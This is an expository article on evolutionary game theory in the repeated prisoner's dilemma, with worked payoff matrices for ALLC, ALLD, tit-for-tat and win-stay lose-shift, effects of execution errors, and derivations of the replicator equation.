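# Replicator dynamics and evolutionarily stable strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

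## Populations, payoffs and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies, or rules for playing a game, spread or die out in a population. Each member follows a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Biologists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour. Economists, philosophers and other social scientists have since adopted it, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out, evolution can mean a change in beliefs and norms as well as in genes. A standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Cooperation can succeed when the same players meet repeatedly, though whether it lasts depends on the other strategies in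 the population.

### The game played once

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The running example has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the same amounts that *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives in euros.

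| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A best reply is the choice that earns the most against a given choice by the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection is therefore the best reply to either move, and a player can work this out without knowing what the partner is thinking or stands to gain. If both players defect for this reason, they earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

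Game theorists usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters only when the game is repeated. If two players took turns defecting while the other cooperated, each would average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 per round, less than the 3 that steady cooperation gives. If the temptation payoff T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and it would no longer be clear that steady cooperation was the more desirable outcome.

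### Repetition with an uncertain end

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, tested the game in early 1950, before it was called the prisoner's dilemma. They persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

In theory, both players should defect in every round of a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma if they know when it ends. They defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds to influence. Since no move in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. The mathematician John Nash, who commented on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report, saw that the argument fails when the players cannot tell which round is the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), ten sentences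 of Nash's comments survive in a footnote. In them, Nash already distinguishes games of fixed length from games that may stop after any round with a fixed probability. He also describes a strategy that can sustain cooperation in the second kind, which is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good.

The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that the same two players meet for another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. At that value, one pair in ten stops after a single round, and about a third of pairs go past the tenth. A pair that has just finished a round will play nine more on average, whether it has played two rounds or fifty. Backward induction can't be used in this game because it has to start from a known last round.

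### Three strategies, three rounds

A strategy for the repeated game must specify what to do in every situation that may arise, and there are too many possible strategies to count. Most of the analysis uses three simple ones. ALLC always cooperates, ALLD always defects, and tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* represents such strategies by three numbers, the chances of cooperating in the first round, after the partner has cooperated, and after the partner has defected. ALLC is then (1, 1, 1), ALLD is (0, 0, 0) and TFT is (1, 1, 0). TFT and ALLC differ only in the third number, so they play identically until their partner defects.

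Suppose a game happens to last three rounds. Any two players who each use ALLC or TFT cooperate throughout, and each earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. ALLD earns 15 against ALLC, which earns nothing. Two ALLD players earn 3 each. When ALLD meets TFT, TFT cooperates in round one and gets 0, while ALLD defects and gets 5. In rounds two and three, TFT copies ALLD's previous defection, and both get 1 per round. ALLD finishes with 7 and TFT with 2.

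| Total over three rounds for | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| ALLD | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| TFT | 9 | 2 | 9 |

After one round with a TFT partner, ALLD has earned 5, while a cooperator would have earned 3. After two rounds, both totals are 6. After three, ALLD has 7 and the cooperator would have 9, and the gap grows by 2 with every further round. Repetition can therefore favor cooperation, because defecting brings a gain only in the first round and a loss in every later round the pair plays.

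TFT still loses its own match against ALLD. It never beats any partner because, as García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, it never defects more often than its partner does. But it can collect 9 from every partner who cooperates and lose little to those who don't. Its success depends on how many of each there are.

(The fixed length is only there to keep the sums short. A player who knew that round three was the last could cooperate twice and then defect, earning 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 against TFT.)

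### From players to populations

In the evolutionary approach, individuals simply have a strategy, without needing to reason about what to do. The theory tracks how common each strategy becomes in the population.

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* distinguishes two time scales. On the short one, individuals with fixed strategies meet at random and play repeated games. On the long one, strategies spread or shrink according to their payoffs. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave two ways this can happen. Individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well, or they may have offspring who play as their parents did, with more successful parents having more offspring. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes the switching in more detail. One individual picks another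 at random, compares earnings and, if the other has earned more, adopts the other's strategy at a rate proportional to the difference. Individuals don't work out a best reply, and they don't need to know that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Nash also described this idea in his 1950 doctoral thesis. In what he called the mass-action interpretation, members of large populations meet at random and learn from experience which strategies give high payoffs, without needing to "go through any complex reasoning processes". The economist Jörgen Weibull explains in a seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that this interpretation was largely unknown until shortly before Nash's Nobel Prize.

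The meaning of a payoff depends on whether strategies spread by inheritance or imitation. Under inheritance, a payoff is a contribution to reproductive success, which a biologist can in principle count. Under imitation, it has to be something that other people can observe and want for themselves. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) states that cultural fitness is not well defined. The same equations are used for both processes, but they are less well founded for imitation.

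Which strategy will spread depends on the current mix. The population state is the list of shares playing ALLC, ALLD and TFT, written x_C, x_D and x_T, which sum to 1. If the population is large and meetings are random, the chance of meeting a TFT player is x_T. A strategy's expected gain, or fitness, is its average payoff against each strategy, weighted by that strategy's share. With the three-round totals and x_C = 0.2, x_D = 0.3 and x_T = 0.5, the expected gain of ALLD is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.4. The first row below gives the expected gains of the other two strategies, and the second row repeats the calculation after a tenth of the population has moved from ALLC to TFT.

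| x_C, x_D, x_T | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.93 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.75 |

In the first population, defectors earn more than the average and spread. In the second, they earn less than the average and their share shrinks, although the game and the number of defectors are the same. The change between populations lowered ALLD's expected payoff by 0.8 and left TFT's unchanged. Unconditional cooperators raise defectors' payoffs, so having too many of them can harm the population by helping defectors spread.

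### Best replies to oneself

Suppose everyone in the population plays the same strategy. A newcomer then meets only that strategy, so its payoff depends on a single column of the three-round table. If the resident strategy is a best reply to itself, no newcomer can do better, and the strategy is called a Nash equilibrium. (The general definition gives each player their own strategy and requires each strategy to be a best reply to the others. In one population that plays against itself, this means the strategy must be a best reply to itself.) The equilibrium is strict if every other strategy does worse against the resident strategy than the resident strategy does against itself.

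Against ALLD, ALLC earns 0, ALLD earns 3 and TFT earns 2, so ALLD is a strict best reply to itself. Against ALLC, ALLD earns 15 and ALLC only 9, so ALLC is not an equilibrium. Against TFT, ALLC and TFT each earn 9 and ALLD earns 7. TFT is therefore an equilibrium, but ALLC does equally well against it, so the payoffs do not keep ALLC out. García and Traulsen report the same two equilibria, ALLD and TFT, for games of uncertain length when δ is large enough. Nobody cooperates in the ALLD population and everybody does in the TFT population, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other.

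A population can also stay unchanged without being at a Nash equilibrium. Weibull points out that people who only imitate can never take up a strategy that nobody is using. A population of only ALLC players would therefore go on cooperating forever, even though a single defector would earn 15 to their 9. Testing whether a population can resist invasion requires adding a few players who use other strategies.

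### Who asked the question

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so often fight by rules. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether restraint could benefit the individual, and they simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. In a population of Hawks, which always fight dangerously, a Hawk averaged −19.5 per contest. A Mouse, which runs from any dangerous attack, averaged +19.5 against the same Hawks, so a population of Hawks could not last. A population of Retaliators, which fight by the rules until their opponent breaks them, could last. No other strategy did better against Retaliator than Retaliator itself did, though Mouse did equally well, much as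 ALLC does against TFT. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy that resists rare newcomers an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS.

Their test applies to a population that has already settled on a strategy. It doesn't cover how the population got there or what happens when it starts far from that state. Taylor and Jonker, who knew of no earlier systematic attempt to model this process, modelled it with what is now called the replicator equation. In this equation, a strategy's share grows at a per-capita rate equal to its expected payoff minus the population average.

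The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton brought repeated play into the subject in 1981, when they applied the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the evolution of cooperation. Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs for a round-robin tournament, which TFT won. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, all submitted by people who had seen the results of the first. These wins made TFT famous, but they depended a good deal on which other programs were entered. When other researchers closely replicated the tournament some twenty years later, with fifty entries, TFT came fourteenth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

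A tournament's organiser decides which strategies take part, but in an evolving population the mix changes with the results, so a strategy that relies on easily exploited partners may run out of them. The first step in following this process is to replace the three-round totals with a payoff matrix, a table of what each strategy earns on average against each of the others when the length of the game is uncertain. The replicator equation then uses the matrix to calculate how each strategy's share of the population changes, and a stability test identifies the strategies that can keep out rare newcomers. After that, one can trace where the population goes from any starting mix. The last step is to check how much of the answer still holds when more strategies may enter, individuals sometimes change strategy at random, the population is small enough for luck to matter, or the players are people.

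## Building the payoff matrix of a repeated game

The payoff matrix A for ALLC, ALLD and TFT has nine entries, where a_ij is the average payoff of strategy i against strategy j. Seven are easy to compute because each player repeats the same move in every round. The other two come from pairing ALLD with TFT, where play changes after the first round.

### Adding up rounds that may never happen

When the length of the game is uncertain, a payoff in a late round counts for less than the same payoff in an early one, because the pair may not get that far. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. If a player would earn u₀ in the first round, u₁ in the second and u₂ in the third, the expected total is

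u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

A player who earns the same amount u in every round has an expected total payoff of u/(1 − δ), or 10u when δ = 0.9. Two cooperators therefore average 30 each and two ALLD players 10 each, while ALLD averages 50 against ALLC, which gets nothing. When ALLD meets TFT, ALLD earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one. There are nine later rounds on average, so ALLD averages 5 + 9 = 14 and TFT averages 0 + 9 = 9.

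Multiplying these totals by 1 − δ, here 0.1, turns them into averages per round. García and Traulsen recommend this step because it puts the repeated game on the same scale as a single round. It also makes payoffs comparable between games with different continuation probabilities, as *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) points out. The result is the matrix for the running example:

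| Average per round for | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TFT | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

In *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a student report that follows a textbook by the mathematician Karl Sigmund, Malik (2020) derives the same matrix by dividing the expected total payoff by the expected number of rounds. ALLD earns (1 − δ)T + δP against TFT, and TFT earns (1 − δ)S + δP against ALLD. With the running payoffs, these equal 5 − 4δ and δ.

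(Other papers write δ as w, ω or λ, and many call it the discount factor. The same sum describes a game that certainly goes on forever between players who value each round at δ times the one before.)

### Other ways to average

A fixed game of ten rounds gives the same nine numbers. ALLD's total against TFT is again 14, or 1.4 per round. The numbers agree because, for these strategies, only the first round differs from the rest. They can differ for other strategies, such as win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. Against ALLD, WSLS starts by cooperating, which earns 0, and then alternates between defecting, which earns 1, and cooperating. ALLD therefore alternates between earning 5 and 1, which averages 3 over ten fixed rounds but 3.11 when δ = 0.9, because the 5 comes first in each pair of rounds. A fixed length also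 reintroduces a known last round, and with it the strategies that cooperate until the end and then defect.

With δ = 0.9, leaving out the factor 1 − δ multiplies every entry by ten. This doesn't change how the strategies compare, so a modeller may use total payoffs instead of per-round averages if everything else in the model is also a total. For example, a deduction of 0.1 per round must become a deduction of 1 per game.

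A more serious mistake is to compute the average payoff per round within each game and then average over games. The number of rounds follows a geometric distribution, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, so short games are common. In games that last one round, ALLD averages 5 against TFT. Giving each game equal weight therefore puts ALLD's entry at about 2.02 instead of 1.4. The correct average gives each round equal weight, because strategies spread according to their total payoff, and a one-round game contributes only one round's payoff to that total.

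Many papers avoid δ by assuming that the game never ends and that later rounds count as much as early ones. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, do this with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As δ approaches 1, ALLD's 1.4 against TFT falls to 1 and TFT's 0.9 against ALLD rises to 1:

| Average per round, no discounting | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
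|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 3 |

As Toupo and colleagues acknowledge, the first round no longer affects the average. This removes the only loss that TFT suffers among defectors, so a lone TFT player in a population of ALLD now earns exactly what everyone else earns. When δ is below 1, it earns less than they do: 0.9 to their 1 at δ = 0.9, and 0.999 to their 1 at δ = 0.999. A very long game therefore differs in kind from an endless one when the result depends on which strategy earns more against ALLD, and a tie there can decide whether TFT can invade.

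### A method for any memory-one strategy

Summing payoffs by hand works when the moves follow an obvious pattern, but it soon becomes impractical when strategies choose at random or sometimes err. A general method exists for memory-one strategies, whose chance of cooperating depends only on what both players did in the previous round. Five numbers define such a strategy: the chance p₀ of cooperating in the first round, and the chances p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, with the player's own move written first.

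| Strategy | p₀ | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| WSLS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let the row player use p and the partner use q. Since each choice depends only on the last outcome, the game moves among the four outcomes as a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone fixes the chances of the next one. A 4×4 transition matrix M holds those chances, with a row for each outcome of the last round and a column for each outcome of the next. To fill a row, look up how likely each player is to cooperate after that outcome:

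| Last round | Row player cooperates with chance g | Partner cooperates with chance h |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC | q_CC |
| CD | p_CD | q_DC |
| DC | p_DC | q_CD |
| DD | p_DD | q_DD |

The players choose independently, so their probabilities multiply. The row's four entries are gh for a next outcome of CC, g(1 − h) for CD, (1 − g)h for DC and (1 − g)(1 − h) for DD.

In the two middle rows of the table, the subscripts of q are the reverse of those of p, because a round in which the row player cooperated and the partner defected is CD to the row player but DC to the partner (Akin 2012, *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

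Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derive the payoff from M for any values of T, R, P and S. The first moves give a starting list of probabilities for CC, CD, DC and DD,

v₀ = (p₀q₀, p₀(1 − q₀), (1 − p₀)q₀, (1 − p₀)(1 − q₀)).

Multiplying by M moves the list on by one round, so after t further rounds it is v₀Mᵗ. Weighting each round by δᵗ, adding them all up and multiplying by 1 − δ gives

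v = (1 − δ)v₀(I + δM + δ²M² + …) = (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The last step is the matrix version of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The four numbers in v add up to 1 and are the shares of play that the pair spends in each outcome, with early rounds counting for more. The row player earns v·(R, S, T, P), which means v_CC R + v_CD S + v_DC T + v_DD P, and the partner earns v·(R, T, S, P). One calculation thus fills two entries of the payoff matrix.

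For TFT against ALLD, the first round is always CD, so v₀ = (0, 1, 0, 0). TFT then copies the defection, and the pair stays in DD. The formula gives v = (0, 0.1, 0, 0.9), so TFT earns 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and ALLD earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, as before. For strategies that remember n rounds, the chain has 4ⁿ states (16 for two rounds), but the calculation is otherwise the same.

Rearranging the formula gives v = (1 − δ)v₀ + δvM. As δ approaches 1, the first-round term (1 − δ)v₀ vanishes, leaving v = vM. The limiting v is therefore a stationary distribution, a list of shares that M leaves unchanged. If every probability of cooperating lies strictly between 0 and 1, M has exactly one stationary distribution, so the first moves don't affect the long-run payoff.

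TFT's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the limit can depend on the first moves. Akin considers two TFT players who never err. If they start at CC or DD, they stay there, and if they start at CD, they alternate between CD and DC forever. Their long-run payoffs from CC, DD and CD are 3, 1 and 2.5 respectively. The equation v = vM holds for all three patterns and any mixture of them, so solving it doesn't determine which payoff to use. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) avoids this problem by keeping a slight discount, so that the first moves determine the payoff.

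### When players make mistakes

Many models add execution errors, in which a player who means to cooperate defects, or the reverse, with probability ε in each round. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) includes them by replacing each cooperation probability p with (1 − 2ε)p + ε. A strategy that would certainly cooperate then does so with probability 1 − ε, and one that would certainly defect cooperates with probability ε. Every entry of M becomes positive, so the stationary distribution is unique again, and TFT against itself has one possible answer instead of three.

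Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. In the next round the victim retaliates while the offender, copying the victim's earlier move, cooperates. They go on trading defections until a second error moves them into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and mutual defection lasts until another error comes along. With ε = 0.01, the transition matrix is:

| From | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
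|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The rows and columns of the transition matrix all add up to 1, so if each outcome has a share of one quarter in one round, it has the same share in the next. This is the stationary distribution, and TFT earns an average of (R + S + T + P)/4 = 2.25 per round against itself. The same holds for any positive ε up to one half. In an endless game, making errors rarer lengthens the spells of cooperation and the feuds equally, so it doesn't change the average payoff.

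WSLS recovers from the same accident in two rounds. The player who defected earned T, so it defects again. The victim earned S, so it switches to defection. Both now earn P, both switch, and cooperation resumes. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) calculate that WSLS earns R + ε(T + 2P + S − 4R) against itself when ε is small, which is 3 − 5ε here. The 5ε loss comes from the partner's errors, each of which gives a player 0 and then 1 instead of two payoffs of 3. A player's own error gives it 5 and then 1, which leaves its total unchanged. With one error in a hundred moves, WSLS earns about 2.95.

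A player can defect against WSLS by accident and lose nothing. This is a peculiarity of these payoffs, and it matters for whether WSLS can keep defectors out.

Errors also change how the strategies fare against each other. The matrix that Imhof and colleagues derive covers endless games with rare errors. The following table sets some of its values beside those for error-free games that start with cooperation:

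| Average per round for | No errors | Very rare errors, endless game |
|---|---|---|
| TFT against TFT | 3 | 2.25 |
| TFT against WSLS | 3 | 2.25 |
| WSLS against TFT | 3 | 2.25 |
| WSLS against WSLS | 3 | 3 |
| WSLS against ALLC | 3 | 4 |
| ALLC against WSLS | 3 | 1.5 |

WSLS and ALLC always cooperate if neither makes errors. If errors are possible, WSLS eventually defects by accident, earns 5, and keeps defecting because ALLC never retaliates. Only another error ends the exploitation, so WSLS exploits ALLC half the time.

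Changing one of a strategy's cooperation probabilities can sharply alter its payoff against itself. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong et al., 2016) contrasts WSLS with Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The two strategies differ only in p_DD, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection, which is 1 for WSLS and 0 for Grim. As errors become rare in an infinitely repeated game, two WSLS players cooperate almost always, while two Grim players almost never do because a single error puts them into lasting defection. Grim's payoff against itself therefore falls towards 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

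### Rare errors or long games

TFT earns 2.25 against itself in the endless game, however small the error rate is, but 3 in a game with no errors. Both figures are correct limits of the same formula, taken in different orders. If ε goes to 0 first, with δ below 1, the players almost never err before their game ends, so the payoff goes to 3 and stays there as δ then goes to 1. If δ goes to 1 first, the players make infinitely many errors even at a tiny error rate, so the payoff is 2.25 and reducing ε afterwards doesn't change it.

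Real games have some finite length and some positive error rate, so their payoffs lie in between. The formula that Sun and colleagues use, with errors possible in the first round too, gives these values for TFT against itself:

| Expected rounds | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.53 |

TFT's payoff depends almost entirely on the number of errors a player makes per game, which is ε times the expected number of rounds. TFT earns 2.90 at 0.1 errors per game and 2.53 at one error per game, which is why each value appears twice. In the running example, with an error rate of one in a hundred, TFT loses about 0.10 to errors and WSLS about 0.05. TFT's well-known weakness to errors is hard to see in games this short.

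Calling a game "infinitely repeated" therefore doesn't determine its payoff matrix. Toupo and colleagues enter 3 for TFT against itself, while Imhof and colleagues enter 2.25, though both describe infinitely repeated games. A modeller explaining a particular population should estimate how many mistakes its members make in one relationship and compute the entry for that number.

Sometimes the choice makes little difference to the final result. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated endless games with error rates of at least one in 10,000, then repeated the simulations with a 0.001 chance of stopping after each round and got essentially the same outcomes. With the payoffs of the running example, that change would have raised TFT's earnings against itself from 2.25 to about 2.90. But Nowak's populations could use any memory-one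 strategy, including many that recover from errors, so the outcomes depended little on TFT. They would depend on it much more in a model with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT.

### Charging for tit-for-tat

TFT has to observe the partner's last move and respond to it, which ALLC and ALLD never do. Toupo and colleagues represent this effort by a complexity cost, c, which they subtract from every entry in TFT's row. With c = 0.1, the running matrix becomes:

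| Average per round for | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TFT | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

The other strategies' payoffs against TFT stay the same, because the cost c reduces only TFT's own payoff. Any positive c breaks the tie between ALLC and TFT, so even a tiny cost changes how the three strategies evolve.

Here c is the loss in payoff per round. If the effort is made only once per game, such as learning to recognise a new partner, a loss of k lowers the average payoff per round by (1 − δ)k. At δ = 0.9, losing 1 once has the same effect as losing 0.1 in every round. Unlike the effect of a per-round loss, the effect of a one-off loss shrinks towards zero as the game grows longer.

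Toupo and colleagues also mention feuds after errors as a reason to subtract a cost c from TFT's payoffs, but a flat cost represents these feuds only roughly. In an endless game with rare errors, TFT's payoff against itself drops by 0.75, while its payoff against ALLC rises slightly, to 3 + ε, because its own accidental defections go unpunished. A single c cannot produce both changes, so it is better to include errors in M and use c only for the effort of playing TFT.

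### Catching a wrong matrix

A few quick tests find most mistakes. Without a complexity cost, every payoff entry must lie between S and T, here between 0 and 5. An entry of 14 means someone forgot the factor 1 − δ. Each row of M must sum to 1, and so must the entries of v. At δ = 0 the payoff matrix must match that of the one-shot game, so ALLD should earn 5 against TFT, and TFT should earn 0.

Akin proves two facts that can be used to check a pair of entries together. The average of the two players' payoffs can't exceed R, and it equals R only if they always cooperate. ALLD and TFT average (1.4 + 0.9)/2 = 1.15, which is below R = 3. The partner's payoff minus the row player's must equal (v_CD − v_DC)(T − S). For TFT against ALLD, the difference is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, which matches (0.1 − 0) × 5 = 0.5.

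The easiest mistake to make in code is forgetting to reverse the subscripts of q. This bug doesn't affect how ALLC, ALLD or WSLS plays, because each cooperates with the same probability after CD as after DC, but it does affect TFT. When TFT is the row player against ALLD, ALLD still earns the correct 1.4. When ALLD is the row player, the faulty program makes TFT cooperate forever and gives ALLD 5. Computing every pair in both orders and comparing the results exposes the bug. In endless games with rare errors, the bug also changes TFT's payoff against itself from 2.25 to about 2.

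For endless games with errors, Malik sets out an independent method, due to William Press and Freeman Dyson, that never computes v. It uses a determinant with these rows:

| Outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC q_CC − 1 | p_CC − 1 | q_CC − 1 | R |
| CD | p_CD q_DC | p_CD − 1 | q_DC | S |
| DC | p_DC q_CD | p_DC | q_CD − 1 | T |
| DD | p_DD q_DD | p_DD | q_DD | P |

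The row player's average payoff is this determinant divided by the one with four 1s in the last column. For two error-free TFT players, both determinants are zero, which indicates that the long-run payoff depends on their first moves.

Formulas need checking as well as programs. Malik's matrix is right, but the report's later comparison of ALLD with TFT gives ALLD's payoff as (1 − ω)T + ωT, where the final T should be P. The misprinted expression equals T for every ω, which would make defection the best reply to TFT in a game of any length. Setting ω close to 1 shows the error, because ALLD's average payoff against TFT should then be close to P = 1, but the formula still gives T = 5.

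## From payoff matrix to replicator equation

The payoff matrix A gives every strategy's expected gain in any population state. Strategy i earns (Ax)_i = a_i1x_1 + a_i2x_2 + …, and the population averages xᵀAx, which is the sum of the gains weighted by the shares. The replicator equation converts gains into growth:

dx_i/dt = x_i[(Ax)_i − xᵀAx].

In a population of half TFT and half ALLD, the running matrix gives TFT a payoff of 1.95 and ALLD 1.2, for an average of 1.575. TFT's per-capita growth rate is therefore 1.95 − 1.575 = 0.375. Because TFT makes up half the population, its share rises at a rate of about 0.19 per unit of time.

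*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) reports that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. Game theory has two standard ways to derive it, one from births and one from imitation.

### Deriving it from births

Taylor and Jonker start from numbers of individuals. Let n_i be the number who play strategy i and N the size of the whole population. Each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. The simplest assumption is exponential growth at a current rate r_i, so that dn_i/dt = r_i n_i. Adding up the types gives dN/dt = r̄N, where r̄ is the average of the r_i weighted by the shares. Since x_i = n_i/N, the quotient rule gives

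dx_i/dt = (dn_i/dt)/N − (n_i/N)(dN/dt)/N = r_i x_i − r̄x_i = x_i(r_i − r̄).

The last step is to set r_i equal to the payoff (Ax)_i, which then measures how many additional individuals a player produces per unit of time. The population as a whole may grow or shrink. If everyone also has the same background rate of births and deaths, that rate adds equally to r_i and r̄ and cancels in r_i − r̄.

It cancels only if it really is the same for everyone. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, worked out what happens when two types would grow at different rates, ρ₁ and ρ₂, even without any interactions. In their model, the effect of the game also depends on how crowded the population is. The share of type 1 then changes in proportion to

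x₁x₂[(ρ₁ − ρ₂)/N + f₁ − f₂],

where f₁ and f₂ are the gains from the game. With equal background rates, the first term disappears and the replicator equation remains. With unequal ones, nobody can follow the shares without also following N. In one of their examples, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which defectors should eliminate cooperators, but the cooperators survive alongside them if their background rate is 1.5 and the defectors' is 1. Anyone who applies the replicator equation to TFT and ALLD is assuming that the two kinds of player would do equally well if they never played.

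### Deriving it from imitation

The second derivation, in Sandholm's (2015) *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses imitation instead of births. Individuals reconsider their strategies at random times. Each one picks another individual at random and, if that individual earns more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

Consider the traffic between strategies i and j. The chance that a j player is reconsidering and has picked an i player is proportional to x_j x_i, and so is the chance of the reverse. Only the lower earner ever switches. The net flow from j to i is therefore x_i x_j[(Ax)_i − (Ax)_j], which is negative if j earns more. Adding up the flows from all strategies j, and using the fact that the shares sum to 1, gives

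dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j[(Ax)_i − (Ax)_j] = x_i[(Ax)_i − xᵀAx].

The constant of proportionality affects only the speed, so it disappears into the choice of time unit.

This derivation assumes that players compare expected payoffs, which they would have to learn from many games. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proved that the replicator equation can also follow when players compare the results of single games. One TFT player may have been lucky in its partner and another unlucky, but with a proportional rule the luck averages out, because the average difference in payoffs equals the difference in average payoffs. With other rules the luck doesn't average out, and the replicator equation doesn't follow.

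The choice of imitation rule can greatly change how common TFT must be before it spreads. Suppose everyone plays one game of exactly ten rounds, compares totals with a randomly chosen person, and copies that person if they did better by any margin. A TFT player scores 30 against another TFT player and 9 against ALLD, while an ALLD player scores 14 against TFT and 10 against another ALLD player. A TFT player therefore beats every ALLD player if it met TFT and loses to all of them if it met ALLD, so TFT spreads only if it makes up more than half of the population. With proportional imitation and the same payoffs, about 6% is enough, because TFT's rare wins are much larger than its frequent losses.

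If people compare long-run average payoffs, the exact rule matters less. With two strategies, any rule that makes people copy the higher earner moves the population in the same direction as the replicator equation, though perhaps at a different speed. Some rules lead to exactly the same equation while using less information. *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists one in which people look only at the payoff of the person they might copy, and another in which they look only at their own and switch more readily when it is low.

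### What the equation assumes

Both derivations treat the shares as smoothly changing numbers, which requires an infinitely large population. In a finite population of size N, each switch changes a share by 1/N, and who switches is random. Sandholm presents a theorem, due to Kurtz (1970), that justifies the approximation. For any finite length of time and any margin of error, the probability that the population stays within that margin of the equation's path throughout tends to 1 as N grows. The guarantee doesn't extend to unlimited time, and over a long enough period a finite population may drift to states that the equation's path would never reach.

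The formula (Ax)_i also assumes that people meet at random and interact in pairs. If TFT players met each other more often than they would at random, their gain would be higher than the formula gives. Random pairwise meetings make gains linear in the shares, which keeps the algebra simple. Gains are generally not linear in games among larger groups, or in Sandholm's example of commuters choosing roads, where a few extra cars make no difference until a road becomes congested.

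Finally, copying is perfect. A TFT player's children and imitators always play TFT, and nobody invents a strategy or adopts one by mistake.

### Shortcuts for working with the equation

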